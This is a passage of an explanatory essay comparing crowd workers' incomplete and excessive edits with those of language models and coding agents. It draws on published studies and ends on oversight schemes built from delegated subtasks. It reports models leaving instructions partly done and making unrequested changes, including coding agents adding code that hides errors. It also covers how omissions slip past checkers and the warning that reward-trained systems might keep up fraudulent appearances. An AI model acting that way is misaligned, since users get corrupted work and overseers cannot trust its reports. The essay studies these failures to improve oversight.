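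In place of an experiment, Jiang and Matsubara (2014), in *Efficient Task Decomposition in Crowdsourcing*, offer a mathematical model. They compare splitting a job into successive stages with splitting it into separate parts, such as paragraphs, and giving each part to one worker who does everything. Each worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and each stage has a difficulty *ω*, with the difficulties adding up to 1. In their simulations, the quality of stage *i* is

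*e*₁^*ω*₁ × *e*₂^*ω*₂ × … × *eᵢ*^*ωᵢ*

The total quality of a job is the sum of the quality of its stages. Because each stage depends on those before it, low effort in the first stage reduces the total most. Suppose that Find, Fix and Verify are equally difficult and everyone makes a full effort, for a total quality of 3. If only the finders reduce their effort to one-eighth, the quality of every stage is halved and the total drops to 1.5. If only the voters do so, the total drops to 2.5. This fits Crowdproof's results, in which the finders missed most of the errors that were left uncorrected.

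In simulations with two to nine subtasks, Jiang and Matsubara found that dividing work into stages produced better results than dividing it by paragraph. But they assumed that someone who does the whole job must split their effort among the stages, while a specialist can put all of it into one. Part of the advantage they found comes from this assumption. They also ignored that what a worker learns by finding an error can help them fix it faster.

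Workers in Jiang and Matsubara's model also earn a share of the value of the finished job, either an equal share or one based on their contribution, whereas Turkers usually got a fixed fee. If a worker in this model got a fixed fee with no risk of rejection, they would make no effort, because effort would not raise their pay. Jiang and Matsubara concede that splitting a task gives workers worse incentives than giving it all to one worker, but they split it anyway because few workers may be willing to do the whole task.

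The closest experimental comparison comes from translation. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, Ambati and others found that a workflow with three successive phases produced better results than collecting five separate translations. Workers who build on an earlier draft may have an advantage over those who start from nothing. Editors always start from a draft, so the benefit could be smaller for them.

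One-stage editing has also produced good results. In the *JFLEG* study, workers who had passed a test corrected whole sentences alone and left few errors in spelling or grammar. The texts and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with Crowdproof, which left 20 of 49 errors in place. But if screening alone can achieve this, a requester with access to tested workers may gain little from separating Find from Fix, at least for single sentences. Separate stages are easier to justify when the requester has to accept any worker, as Soylent did.

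## Doing too little and too much when language models edit

Language models can now do the proofreading and shortening that Soylent sent to Turkers. They too leave mistakes uncorrected and make changes nobody asked for. Bernstein and colleagues attributed both behaviours in Turkers to a wish to show that they had earned their fee, but models are not paid and have no approval rate to protect. Similar edits may therefore have different causes, and a remedy that works on people may fail on models.

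Training may influence models roughly as the fee influences crowd workers. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that it scores higher. If the scoring favours answers that look thorough, the model could learn to make needless changes, much as the imaginary worker Ben did when he thought the requester judged diligence by the amount of red on the page. This is a guess, because researchers have mostly measured models' edits without tracing them to particular features of training.

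### Soylent's shortening task, done by a model

The most direct comparison with crowd workers is dated, since it used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, rebuilt Soylent's shortening function with the model in place of the workers. Their version, Soylent-LLM, sent GPT-3.5 separate requests to find wordy passages, rewrite them and vote on the rewrites. They ran it on the five texts from Soylent's tests and compared its shortest versions with the crowd's, without knowing which method had produced each one.

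| | Crowd | Soylent-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to phrases | 42 | 12 |
| Edits to whole sentences | 12 | 36 |
| Share affecting whole sentences | 22% | 75% |

GPT-3.5 made slightly fewer edits than the crowd, but its edits affected more of the text. This looks like a step towards the Eager Beaver, though the design of the workflow may explain much of it. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 separate requests for editing, merging and deleting because it did better that way, whereas Soylent's workers could do all three in one task. Separate steps for merging and deleting are likely to produce more edits to whole sentences. A request to shorten a text also allows cutting sentences, so these counts don't show that the model exceeded its instructions.

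GPT-3.5 sometimes tried to shorten a phrase that wasn't in the text, and it sometimes altered quotations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore added checks, run by ordinary software, that rejected any edit unless the phrase was in the original, the replacement was shorter and the quotations were unchanged. These checks are easy to run and consistent, but they don't test whether a shorter sentence still means the same thing.

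The researchers also tried three single-prompt versions. One just asked GPT-3.5 to shorten the text, another added a target length, and the third asked it to find, fix and verify within one answer. They tested all of these on 100 news articles of more than 500 words. The plain request, like the one given to the worker who supplied ten adjectives, didn't specify how much was enough. It produced texts averaging about 126 words, so an author who wanted to trim a long article by a tenth would have lost at least three-quarters of it.

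Giving the model a target length helped when the target was short, but the model still missed longer targets. Soylent-LLM was the most accurate at longer lengths and poor at drastic cuts. On Soylent's five texts, it also changed less than the plain request did and kept more of the writer's voice, while the plain request tended to make the voice more formal. The version that did everything in one prompt behaved much like Soylent-LLM but was less accurate. Splitting the work therefore restrained the model, but it took about 127 calls to GPT-3.5 and 105 seconds per article, compared with one call and nine seconds. It also left some abrupt transitions, because the model edited parts of the text separately, as Soylent's workers had.

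Results from another attempt were less clear. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied how well models could replace people in crowdsourcing workflows that students rebuilt. Three students used Find-Fix-Verify, and according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the student evaluators did not consistently prefer the results to those of a single prompt. Wu and colleagues found that success still depended partly on how well the person designing the workflow understood what models could do.

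### Edits that should cancel out

Testing newer models on long documents is difficult because someone has to know what each edited document should look like. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this problem by using edits that can be undone. For example, they asked a model to split an organization's accounts into one file for each type of expense. Then they gave the files to the same model in a new session and asked it to merge them in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the result would match the original accounts.

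Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python programs. Software compares the restored document with the original by content, not wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply. The researchers put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, on each set of documents.

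| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 was about half. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 86% of the loss came from round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, and most of its runs had no such failure. An author who checked the first few edits might easily find nothing wrong and stop checking. Python programs were the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly.

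Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test, so these results don't predict what happens in ordinary office work. It also points out that commercial systems can reduce such losses with extra checks and specialized tools. The newest model the researchers tested dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the preceding 16 months, so later models probably lose less.

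### Why deletion isn't laziness

Laban and colleagues divided the losses into deletion, where content had disappeared, and corruption, where it was still there but wrong. They counted the items in each document, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after a round trip. If *n* is the number of items in the original, *m* the number in the restored version and *s* the score on a scale from 0 to 1, then

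coverage = *m* / *n*, up to a maximum of 1

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − *s*

Suppose a recipe starts with ten ingredients, comes back with eight of them, and scores 0.7. Coverage is then 0.8, so deletion accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 lost and corruption for the other 0.1.

By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the losses for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, the models differed less, and deletion made up 28% to 43% of failures.

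Deleting an ingredient is almost the opposite of what a Lazy Turker does, so such deletions don't show that weak models are lazy and strong ones eager. The worker who corrected only "comradeship" left the rest of the essay unchanged. A model that drops an ingredient has made a change nobody requested, which is an error of commission. A model that returned every document untouched would score 100 on DELEGATE-52.

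Corruption isn't the same as eagerness either. An Eager Beaver adds things to help, and 800 grams of butter doesn't seem to help anyone. Corruption also includes invented content, items in the wrong order, faulty arithmetic and broken formatting. Some of these could come from a misguided attempt to improve the document, but others look like plain slips. Because the formula only counts items, a model that drops two ingredients and invents two others gets a deletion score of zero.

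Some of the models' errors may come from copying. In the main experiment, the models had to write out the whole document again for every edit, so each edit was a chance to miscopy something, whereas a Turker correcting a misspelling could leave the other words alone. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading, writing and processing files, which could have let them change only what was necessary. With the tools, their scores ended up six points lower on average, but they still rewrote files themselves more often than they edited them with code, so the experiment doesn't rule out copying as a major cause.

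### Work left partly done

Because an untouched document would get a perfect score, the researchers checked that the models were attempting the edits. They used GPT 5.4 to compare the instruction, input and output for 12,409 steps. It classified 93.8% of the steps as full or partial attempts, and only 3.0% as cases where a model returned the text unchanged, returned almost nothing or wrote something unrelated.

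But in 16.7% of the steps, the model attempted only part of the instruction. This is the closest match to the Lazy Turker in these results, and resembles the workers who found a picture of Yosemite but ignored the request for its licence. Incomplete edits were also easier to undo. Even among round trips with near-perfect scores, 9.5% of the steps were incomplete, so Laban and colleagues acknowledged that they might have overstated the models' abilities.

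The 16.7% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately sampled both good and bad results, included very weak models, and relied on the judgement of one of the models they were testing. It also doesn't show why the models left things out. A Turker who skips the second half of a request saves time they could spend on another paid task, whereas a model may have failed to combine several instructions or lost track of one in a long document.

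The researchers did not test whether better instructions would reduce incomplete work, but they warned that training could increase it. A model trained to score well on these round trips might learn to make no edits at all. The researchers proposed rewarding models for following the instruction as well as for preserving the content. This may be a closer resemblance to crowd work, since rewarding the wrong visible result could lead either a person or a model to do too little.

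### Over-correction of grammar

Models more clearly do too much when asked to correct grammar. The usual test is whether they keep to minimal edits, which only fix errors. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on essays by learners of English. They first gave the models a short instruction to return each sentence with all grammatical and spelling errors fixed, or to copy it if there were none. The models found many of the errors but also made many changes that weren't in the answer key, such as swapping in synonyms or rephrasing correct clauses.

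Next, Karpo and Chernodub told the models to make "MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and not to paraphrase or improve the style. The precision and recall they report for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, show the instruction's effect. For every 100 errors in the answer key, the model's changes work out roughly as follows.

| | Short instruction | Minimal-edit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 104 | 49 |
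| Errors corrected | 47 | 28 |
| Unneeded changes | 57 | 21 |
| Errors missed | 53 | 72 |

The instruction prevented about 35 unneeded changes by Qwen3-8B, but also 19 real corrections. It made the model more selective, but mostly it made the model do less. An author who thought a missed error twice as bad as an unneeded change would still have slightly preferred the original, overeager version. Recall fell for all seven models, by 6 to 22 percentage points. F0.5, which penalizes an unneeded change more than a missed error, rose for six of them and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the "unneeded" changes may also have been good corrections that were missing from the answer key.

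More detailed guidance recovered part of the loss. Adding eight examples of corrected sentences raised recall again for six of the seven models. Adding a list of 25 permitted error types helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made most of the others worse. Karpo and Chernodub then had another model revise the instructions repeatedly, keeping only the revisions that improved the score. With the resulting prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on a separate test.

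Training achieved almost the same result as prompting. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 for the task, and Karpo and Chernodub report that it scored 78.70 on the same test. During training, the researchers gradually increased the share of sentences that needed no editing. Developers of some earlier systems had removed such sentences from their training data, which gave the systems less practice at leaving good text alone. Karpo and Chernodub ran each of their set-ups only once, so the 0.38-point gap is too small to show that training works better than a good prompt.

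Voting can also help. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes having one model correct a sentence several times and keeping only the edits that appear in most of the corrections. This resembles Soylent's rule that at least two workers must mark a passage, but the threshold is stricter. With eight runs of Qwen3-8B, the method scored 68.7 on the test where Gemini scored 78.32. But eight runs of one model are likely to share its tendencies, so if the model nearly always replaces "big" with "large", the vote will keep the change.

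Karpo and Chernodub also found by accident that giving models more sentences at once makes them edit less. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% of sentences untouched when it got them one at a time and 50.5% when it got them in batches of 120. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 43.8% to 80.7%. With larger batches, precision went up, recall went down, and more awkward phrasing remained.

A person correcting 120 sentences might produce the same pattern out of boredom. Models don't get bored, and Karpo and Chernodub suspect that the larger batch spreads the model's attention, a mechanism that weighs how much each word matters to the others, more thinly over the text, though they did not test this. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat the number of edits as a measure of effort, since a model that makes too few edits in a large batch may make too many when given a single sentence.

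### Unrequested changes by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and change a project's files and run tests. A programmer who asks one to fix a small bug may get back a long set of changes and have to read them all. But length alone doesn't show that the agent did too much, because a thorough fix can require changes in several places.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful solutions to coding tasks by 18 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They removed one block of changed lines at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They did the same with human developers' changes for the same tasks.

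On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But the extra work was often useful, like a proofreader's comment pointing out a factual error. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation, which many programmers would be glad to have even if nobody requested them. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

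In the program code itself, an average of 11% of an agent's blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. A stricter check reversed the result, with the agents' share 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'. But that check also counted a block as needed if it had the same effect as the developers' version, which favored the developers. The ordinary tests miss some things that a program needs to do, so they overstate the waste in both groups. It remains unclear whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

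Goel and colleagues checked the unneeded blocks that agents added and found that 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error it would otherwise have reported. Very few were left over from debugging. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while producing the fix itself, so removing temporary files and print statements would barely help.

The amount of unneeded code also varied between models that were about equally good at the tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% of them and left an average of 1.23 unneeded blocks in each solution, while Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% and left 0.34. At least on these tasks, then, overediting is not simply a result of being more capable. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, however, the models that solved more tended to leave more unneeded code.

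Prompts have had mixed success in reducing unneeded edits. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which instructions to preserve existing code, or training that took the size of edits into account, reduced unneeded changes to single functions. But another study found that asking for minimal changes barely helped across whole projects. Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded blocks from training examples, but have not tested this.

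They tested two ways of cleaning up afterwards. In the first, they asked each model to justify every block of its own work and drop any it couldn't justify. In the second, software removed each block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

| | Model checks its own work | Software removes blocks and runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded blocks found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
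| Removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Solutions that still worked | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The models were cautious when reviewing their own work and missed about two-thirds of the excess. The software found more of it, but over half of what it removed was needed, and it broke about one solution in nine. It also worked on only 2,495 of the solutions, because many agents had not left suitable tests, so the two columns cover different sets of work. Even so, the figures illustrate how a remedy for doing too much can lead to doing too little, as the minimal-edit instruction did for grammar.

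### Crowd workers who used language models

Turkers could use language models too. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that as many as 46% of workers did so when paid to summarize the abstracts of 16 medical papers. The researchers based the estimate on a classifier they built to distinguish human writing from a model's. Such classifiers make mistakes, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of work, since summarizing is particularly easy for a model. But workers paid by the piece had a clear reason to use anything that saved them time.

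This makes minimal effort much harder to recognize. The Lazy Turker who corrected only "comradeship" left a paragraph full of errors, and anyone who read it could tell the job was unfinished. A worker who pasted the same paragraph into a model could have returned polished prose without reading it. If the model had also replaced phrases that were fine, the author would have received an Eager Beaver's edit from someone who put in less effort than the Lazy Turker.

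Ben, the imaginary worker who stopped at eight changes to save time, would have no reason to stop there if he used a language model, because pasting in a paragraph takes the same time whether the model makes one change or 30. Questions meant to prove that a worker has read the text, such as a request for four to six keywords, also lose much of their value, because a model can answer them.

Agreement between workers is also weaker evidence when they use the same language model. Soylent's find stage relied on workers judging the text separately. If three of the ten finders had pasted the paragraph into the same model, they might all have marked the same passage, and the software would have counted the model's output as three separate judgments.

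## What the two behaviours imply for oversight built from delegated subtasks

Soylent's designers split up paragraphs because they couldn't trust one stranger with a whole one. Some AI safety researchers want to split up work because it may be too large or too hard for any one person to judge. In decomposed oversight, each worker, whether a person or a model, sees only part of a job and does or judges a small piece of it, and someone combines the answers. If the workers behave like Soylent's Turkers, some will skip part of their piece and others will add things nobody asked for, and the person in charge may not find out.

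### Amplification and factored cognition

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge well. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person's quick opinion may be poor, and it could take ten years to learn how a design works in practice.

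Their method, iterated amplification, gives a person several copies of the model as assistants. The person might ask one copy to compare the costs of the two designs and another to look for risks, then combine the answers into a verdict. The model then learns to give that verdict without help. If the person with assistants does slightly better than the model alone, the model improves, its copies become better assistants, and the cycle can repeat. At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work. If everything goes well, the final model's answers approximate those of an exponentially large team of people.

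Christiano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one, the model received a fixed way of shuffling up to 64 items and had to give the position of one item after up to 63 repeats of that shuffle. The method splits a question about 40 shuffles into two questions about 20, first where the item ends up and then where an item starting from that position ends up.

The model learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up realistic tasks.

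The non-profit Ought studied that question with human participants, under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as solving difficult problems with small contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". In its thought experiment, the reader has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy could call on 100 more, the reader would have 10,100 helpers.

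### What the schemes assume about effort and restraint

The imaginary copies are "just as capable and motivated as you are", so none of them would correct one misspelling and stop. Christiano and colleagues make a similar assumption about models. They argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a team of people because each copy has been trained only to solve the problem in front of it, so nobody has to manage incentives or office politics.

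Ought later tried to delegate work without relying on the experts' good faith. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes delegating to experts "who are only trying to optimize clear feedback signals", which also fairly describes Ana and Ben, the imaginary workers who edited for a fee. In Ought's experiments, a judge had to find out what a critic thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, a different judge went through the same process to decide which expert's answer to believe.

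This set-up still depends on the judges' effort. Ought found that even skilled, well-trained participants made mistakes, such as misreading the question. It began giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote.

Restraint gets less attention, partly because the format limits what each worker can change. A copy answering a question about building costs can't rewrite another copy's answer about risks, just as Soylent's fixers couldn't edit outside their patch. But a worker can still spend too long on a question or write too much. Ought (2018) reported that in early trials it told people not to use all the available time, then dropped such rules to simplify participation. In later trials, it was unclear whether someone who couldn't use their remaining time well should use it anyway or hand it back. Participants proposed norms but didn't consistently follow them.

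In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) call factored cognition "superficially similar to crowdsourcing" but regard crowdsourcing as a useful source of evidence. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to human organizations, which often outperform individuals, but don't discuss studies of crowd work.

### How skipped and excess work could go unnoticed

The reason to expect trouble rests on three premises:

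1. Each worker sees only a part of the job.
2. Each worker's reward depends on output that someone can see.
3. Checkers see what workers submit, but not what they leave out.

If all three hold, a worker can skip the hard part of a subtask, collect the same reward and go unnoticed. A worker can also add something unnecessary, and later workers may not know that it was never part of the job.

Suppose a worker asked to find the risks in a transit design reports only that a river could flood one of the tunnels. The answer is true and relevant, and the person combining the answers doesn't know that the design has four other serious risks, so they have no reason to ask for more. Another worker, asked about building costs, adds a guess about passenger numbers to be helpful. Someone forecasting ticket sales might then use the guess as if it were a finding.

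Crowd workers and Ought's judges usually had a limited view. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, however, the model was given the whole problem, while the program standing in for the person worked from subquestions, their answers and a few isolated facts. A model given the whole problem is less likely to make the kind of mistake two Turkers made when each shortened half of a sentence and the halves no longer matched. But an overseer who has seen much less would have trouble noticing what the model left out.

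Whether models are rewarded for how their output looks depends on how developers train them. The model in the puzzle experiments learned to predict the answers of the person-and-assistants team, so it was not rewarded for looking thorough. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use the team's judgements as a reward for the model to maximize. A model trained that way would be rewarded for pleasing its judges, as a Turker is. Christiano and colleagues also warn that a system trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might "maintain fraudulent appearances".

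Training by imitation has a weakness too, because the model will probably learn to name one risk and stop if the people giving the examples tend to do so.

### Missing evidence that judges overlooked

The best evidence about what checkers miss comes from Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

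Judges saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely it was to be sound. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance, so they weren't relying on what they already knew about the films.

The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Under the rule they used to study mistakes, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For eight of those nine false claims, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

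One of these arguments concluded that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading, but the reason was its artistic treatment of history. The argument contained no evidence that the politics had pleased the reviewer, and the judges overlooked this. The second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation from the review could show directly that the argument was missing something.

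The judges weren't necessarily lazy, since eight of the nine arguments also had steps that Ought considered too complex, and experts had written the arguments to make false claims look true. But a Lazy Turker's work would leave the same kind of gap, and these judges missed it even though their only task was to estimate how likely a claim was from the evidence in front of them. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain the problem in their own words, but had not tried it.

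Under a stricter rule, Ought counted a step as sound only if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it a better than 23% chance. With this rule, the method accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the rule after seeing the results, so it might do worse on new arguments. Judges disagreed so much that small changes to the rule could make the method look much better or worse.

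Checkers can find omissions if they see the original task and material as well as the result. When Laban and colleagues had a model compare the instruction, input and output of document edits, it classified about one in six as only partly attempted. But such a checker has to read everything the worker read, which is practical for a recipe and impractical when the work was delegated because the material is too large for any one overseer.

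### Programmers without a manager

Ought's Relay experiment tested what happens when people want the job to succeed but nobody divides it up for them. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require writing a program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone new. One player working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem.

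Together the players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Some of the other 36 had few players, so we can infer little about how they would have ended with more. But on one problem that had many, a mistake in a single line of code remained until the last of 41 players, who had up to seven hours between them. Every player could see the code, but it was long and complicated, and Goldhaber and Evans think ten minutes was too short to find the mistake. Limiting people's time can therefore have much the same effect as limiting how much of the work they can see.

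Players could also do too much. One wrote in a comment on the report that they had sometimes received a ten-page document listing everything others had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, they spent their whole turn reading. The people who wrote the notes were presumably trying to help, but a page that takes one minute to read takes up a tenth of every later turn until someone deletes it.

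Ought reported that groups did better when players made small contributions and left the problem in a better state for the next person, instead of making as much progress as they could themselves. Players usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. So even motivated people had to learn restraint, and people can behave like Eager Beavers without being paid or fearing rejection.

Some useful habits developed without a manager. Players put square brackets around parts of the notes or crossed them out to show others what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy up. The player who had complained about long documents made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Three players solved one problem in quick succession.

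The experiment had no comparison group, and some players might not have been able to solve the problems alone either. Goldhaber later wrote that it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame. Players also found it hard to trust code written by strangers, since earlier players did introduce bugs. Ought responded by moving to small, stable teams.

Adding more structure created other difficulties. In seven one-hour sessions, Ought had seven to ten people from AI research organizations answer reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, by splitting them into subquestions. Most sessions limited each contribution to 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Participants rushed, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters.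 Such a limit restrains people who tend to write too much, but it also gives a careful worker less room to mention a fifth risk.

In the album-review experiments, one question ran for over two months without an answer, despite 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. To finish sooner, Ought let the two experts agree to examine only one branch of the argument and concede the rest. This saves a lot of work but leaves any problems in the other branches unexamined. Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of them suited only this game, so it decided to have its own staff develop the strategies instead.

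### When ten subtasks must all be sound

When a job depends on many subtasks, a small failure rate in each becomes a large one for the whole job. Suppose a job has ten subtasks, all of which must be sound, and each fails independently 30% of the time. The whole job then succeeds only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). With a 20% failure rate per subtask, it succeeds about 11% of the time. For the job to succeed 90% of the time, each subtask could fail only about 1% of the time.

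The table starts from a 30% failure rate and varies the assumptions about how failures combine, which matter at least as much as the rate. The 30% comes from Soylent's rule of thumb for poor results on open-ended tasks, so it isn't an estimate for any oversight scheme.

| Assumption | Chance that the job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every failure matters, and failures are independent | 2.8% |
| Half of the failures are harmless | 20% |
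| Half are harmless, and later workers repair half of the rest | 46% |
| Five workers do each subtask, and a majority must get it right | 17% |
| Five workers do each subtask, and someone can always pick out a good answer | 98% |
| The same, but one subtask in ten is beyond every worker | 35% |
| All ten subtasks succeed or fail together | 70% |

Giving the same subtask to several workers helps a lot if someone can recognise a good answer, and much less if the workers just vote. It therefore suits tasks like Sudoku, Ought's example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve. It is less suited to listing risks, because nobody can tell that a list is complete by looking at it.

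Shared blind spots make redundancy much less useful, since the fifth worker misses what the other four missed. But if a worker's failures on different subtasks tend to occur together, the whole job succeeds more often than it would if they were independent. A model that misunderstands the instructions on 30% of jobs and does everything right on the rest succeeds 70% of the time. The ten-subtask calculation is therefore too pessimistic for a single model with consistent habits, although those habits would be dangerous if they caused the same failure on every important job.

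Omissions can limit how much checking helps. Suppose half of the failures are harmless, as in the table's second row, and the harmful 15% is made up of 10% where a worker left out something important and 5% where a worker added something wrong. A checker who catches every wrong addition but no omissions raises the chance of success from 20% to 35%. A checker who also catches half of the omissions raises it to 60%.

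How many failures are harmless depends on the task. In the shuffling puzzle, no two items end up in the same place, so a wrong answer about the first 20 shuffles leads to a wrong final answer unless a second mistake cancels it. If the model is right about 20 shuffles 95% of the time, it will get two such questions right only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly lower after each level of splitting, because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers at the level below. Training still worked, partly because the model had to reach 85% accuracy before moving on to larger puzzles.

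The same multiplication can make a scheme reject good work. Ought's arguments about film reviews averaged just over four steps, and every step had to pass. If each sound step had an independent 85% chance of passing, half of the true claims would be rejected. Half were rejected under the rule Ought used to study mistakes, but partly because experts had chosen ambiguous claims or argued for them badly.

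### How far the comparison with crowd workers goes

There are good reasons to doubt that models will fail in the same ways Turkers did. A model isn't working for a fee and has no other task waiting. An overseer can also run it again on the same question, compare the answers and keep a complete record. Hiring four more people for every subtask would be expensive, but running a model four more times may not be. Copies of a model can also work one after another, which Christiano and colleagues consider an advantage over human teams because many tasks are hard to do in parallel.

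They also set a much lower bar than the ten-subtask calculation does. Amplification can work when some answers are wrong, as long as a person with ten assistants does better than one assistant alone. Even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from. A transit study that handles one of its ten questions badly may still be much better than a snap judgement.

This reply is strong for tasks where partial answers are useful, but weaker for managing the security of a large computer network, another of their examples of work beyond human scale. An attacker may need only one weakness that nobody looked for, so nine good answers out of ten might not be enough.

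The difference in incentives is also smaller than it first appears. Language models leave parts of instructions undone and make changes nobody asked for, even though they aren't paid. The Relay volunteers show that people can also do too much without pay. Designers of oversight schemes therefore have to plan for both behaviours, whether or not the workers have a motive for them.

Repeating a subtask works best against random slips. If a model usually overlooks flood risks, running it five times will probably produce five lists that omit them, and their agreement may make the overseer more confident. Using people instead no longer guarantees independent answers, since several of them may consult the same model.

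Designing subtasks so that gaps are visible is a better approach than checking submitted answers more closely, which won't reveal the missing risk because it isn't in any of them. *Break It Down*, by Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, gives the example of ranking a large set of photographs by comparing them two at a time. For 100 photographs there are 4,950 possible pairs, and software can list any that nobody has compared, though it can't detect whether a worker thought carefully about a comparison.

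The instruction "Search for any risks" doesn't list what to check. An overseer could replace it with specific questions about risks such as flooding, fire and cost overruns, so that a blank answer would be obvious. They could also plant a known flaw in some designs to see whether workers find it, as a requester can plant a spelling mistake. Both methods work only for risks the overseer has already thought of.
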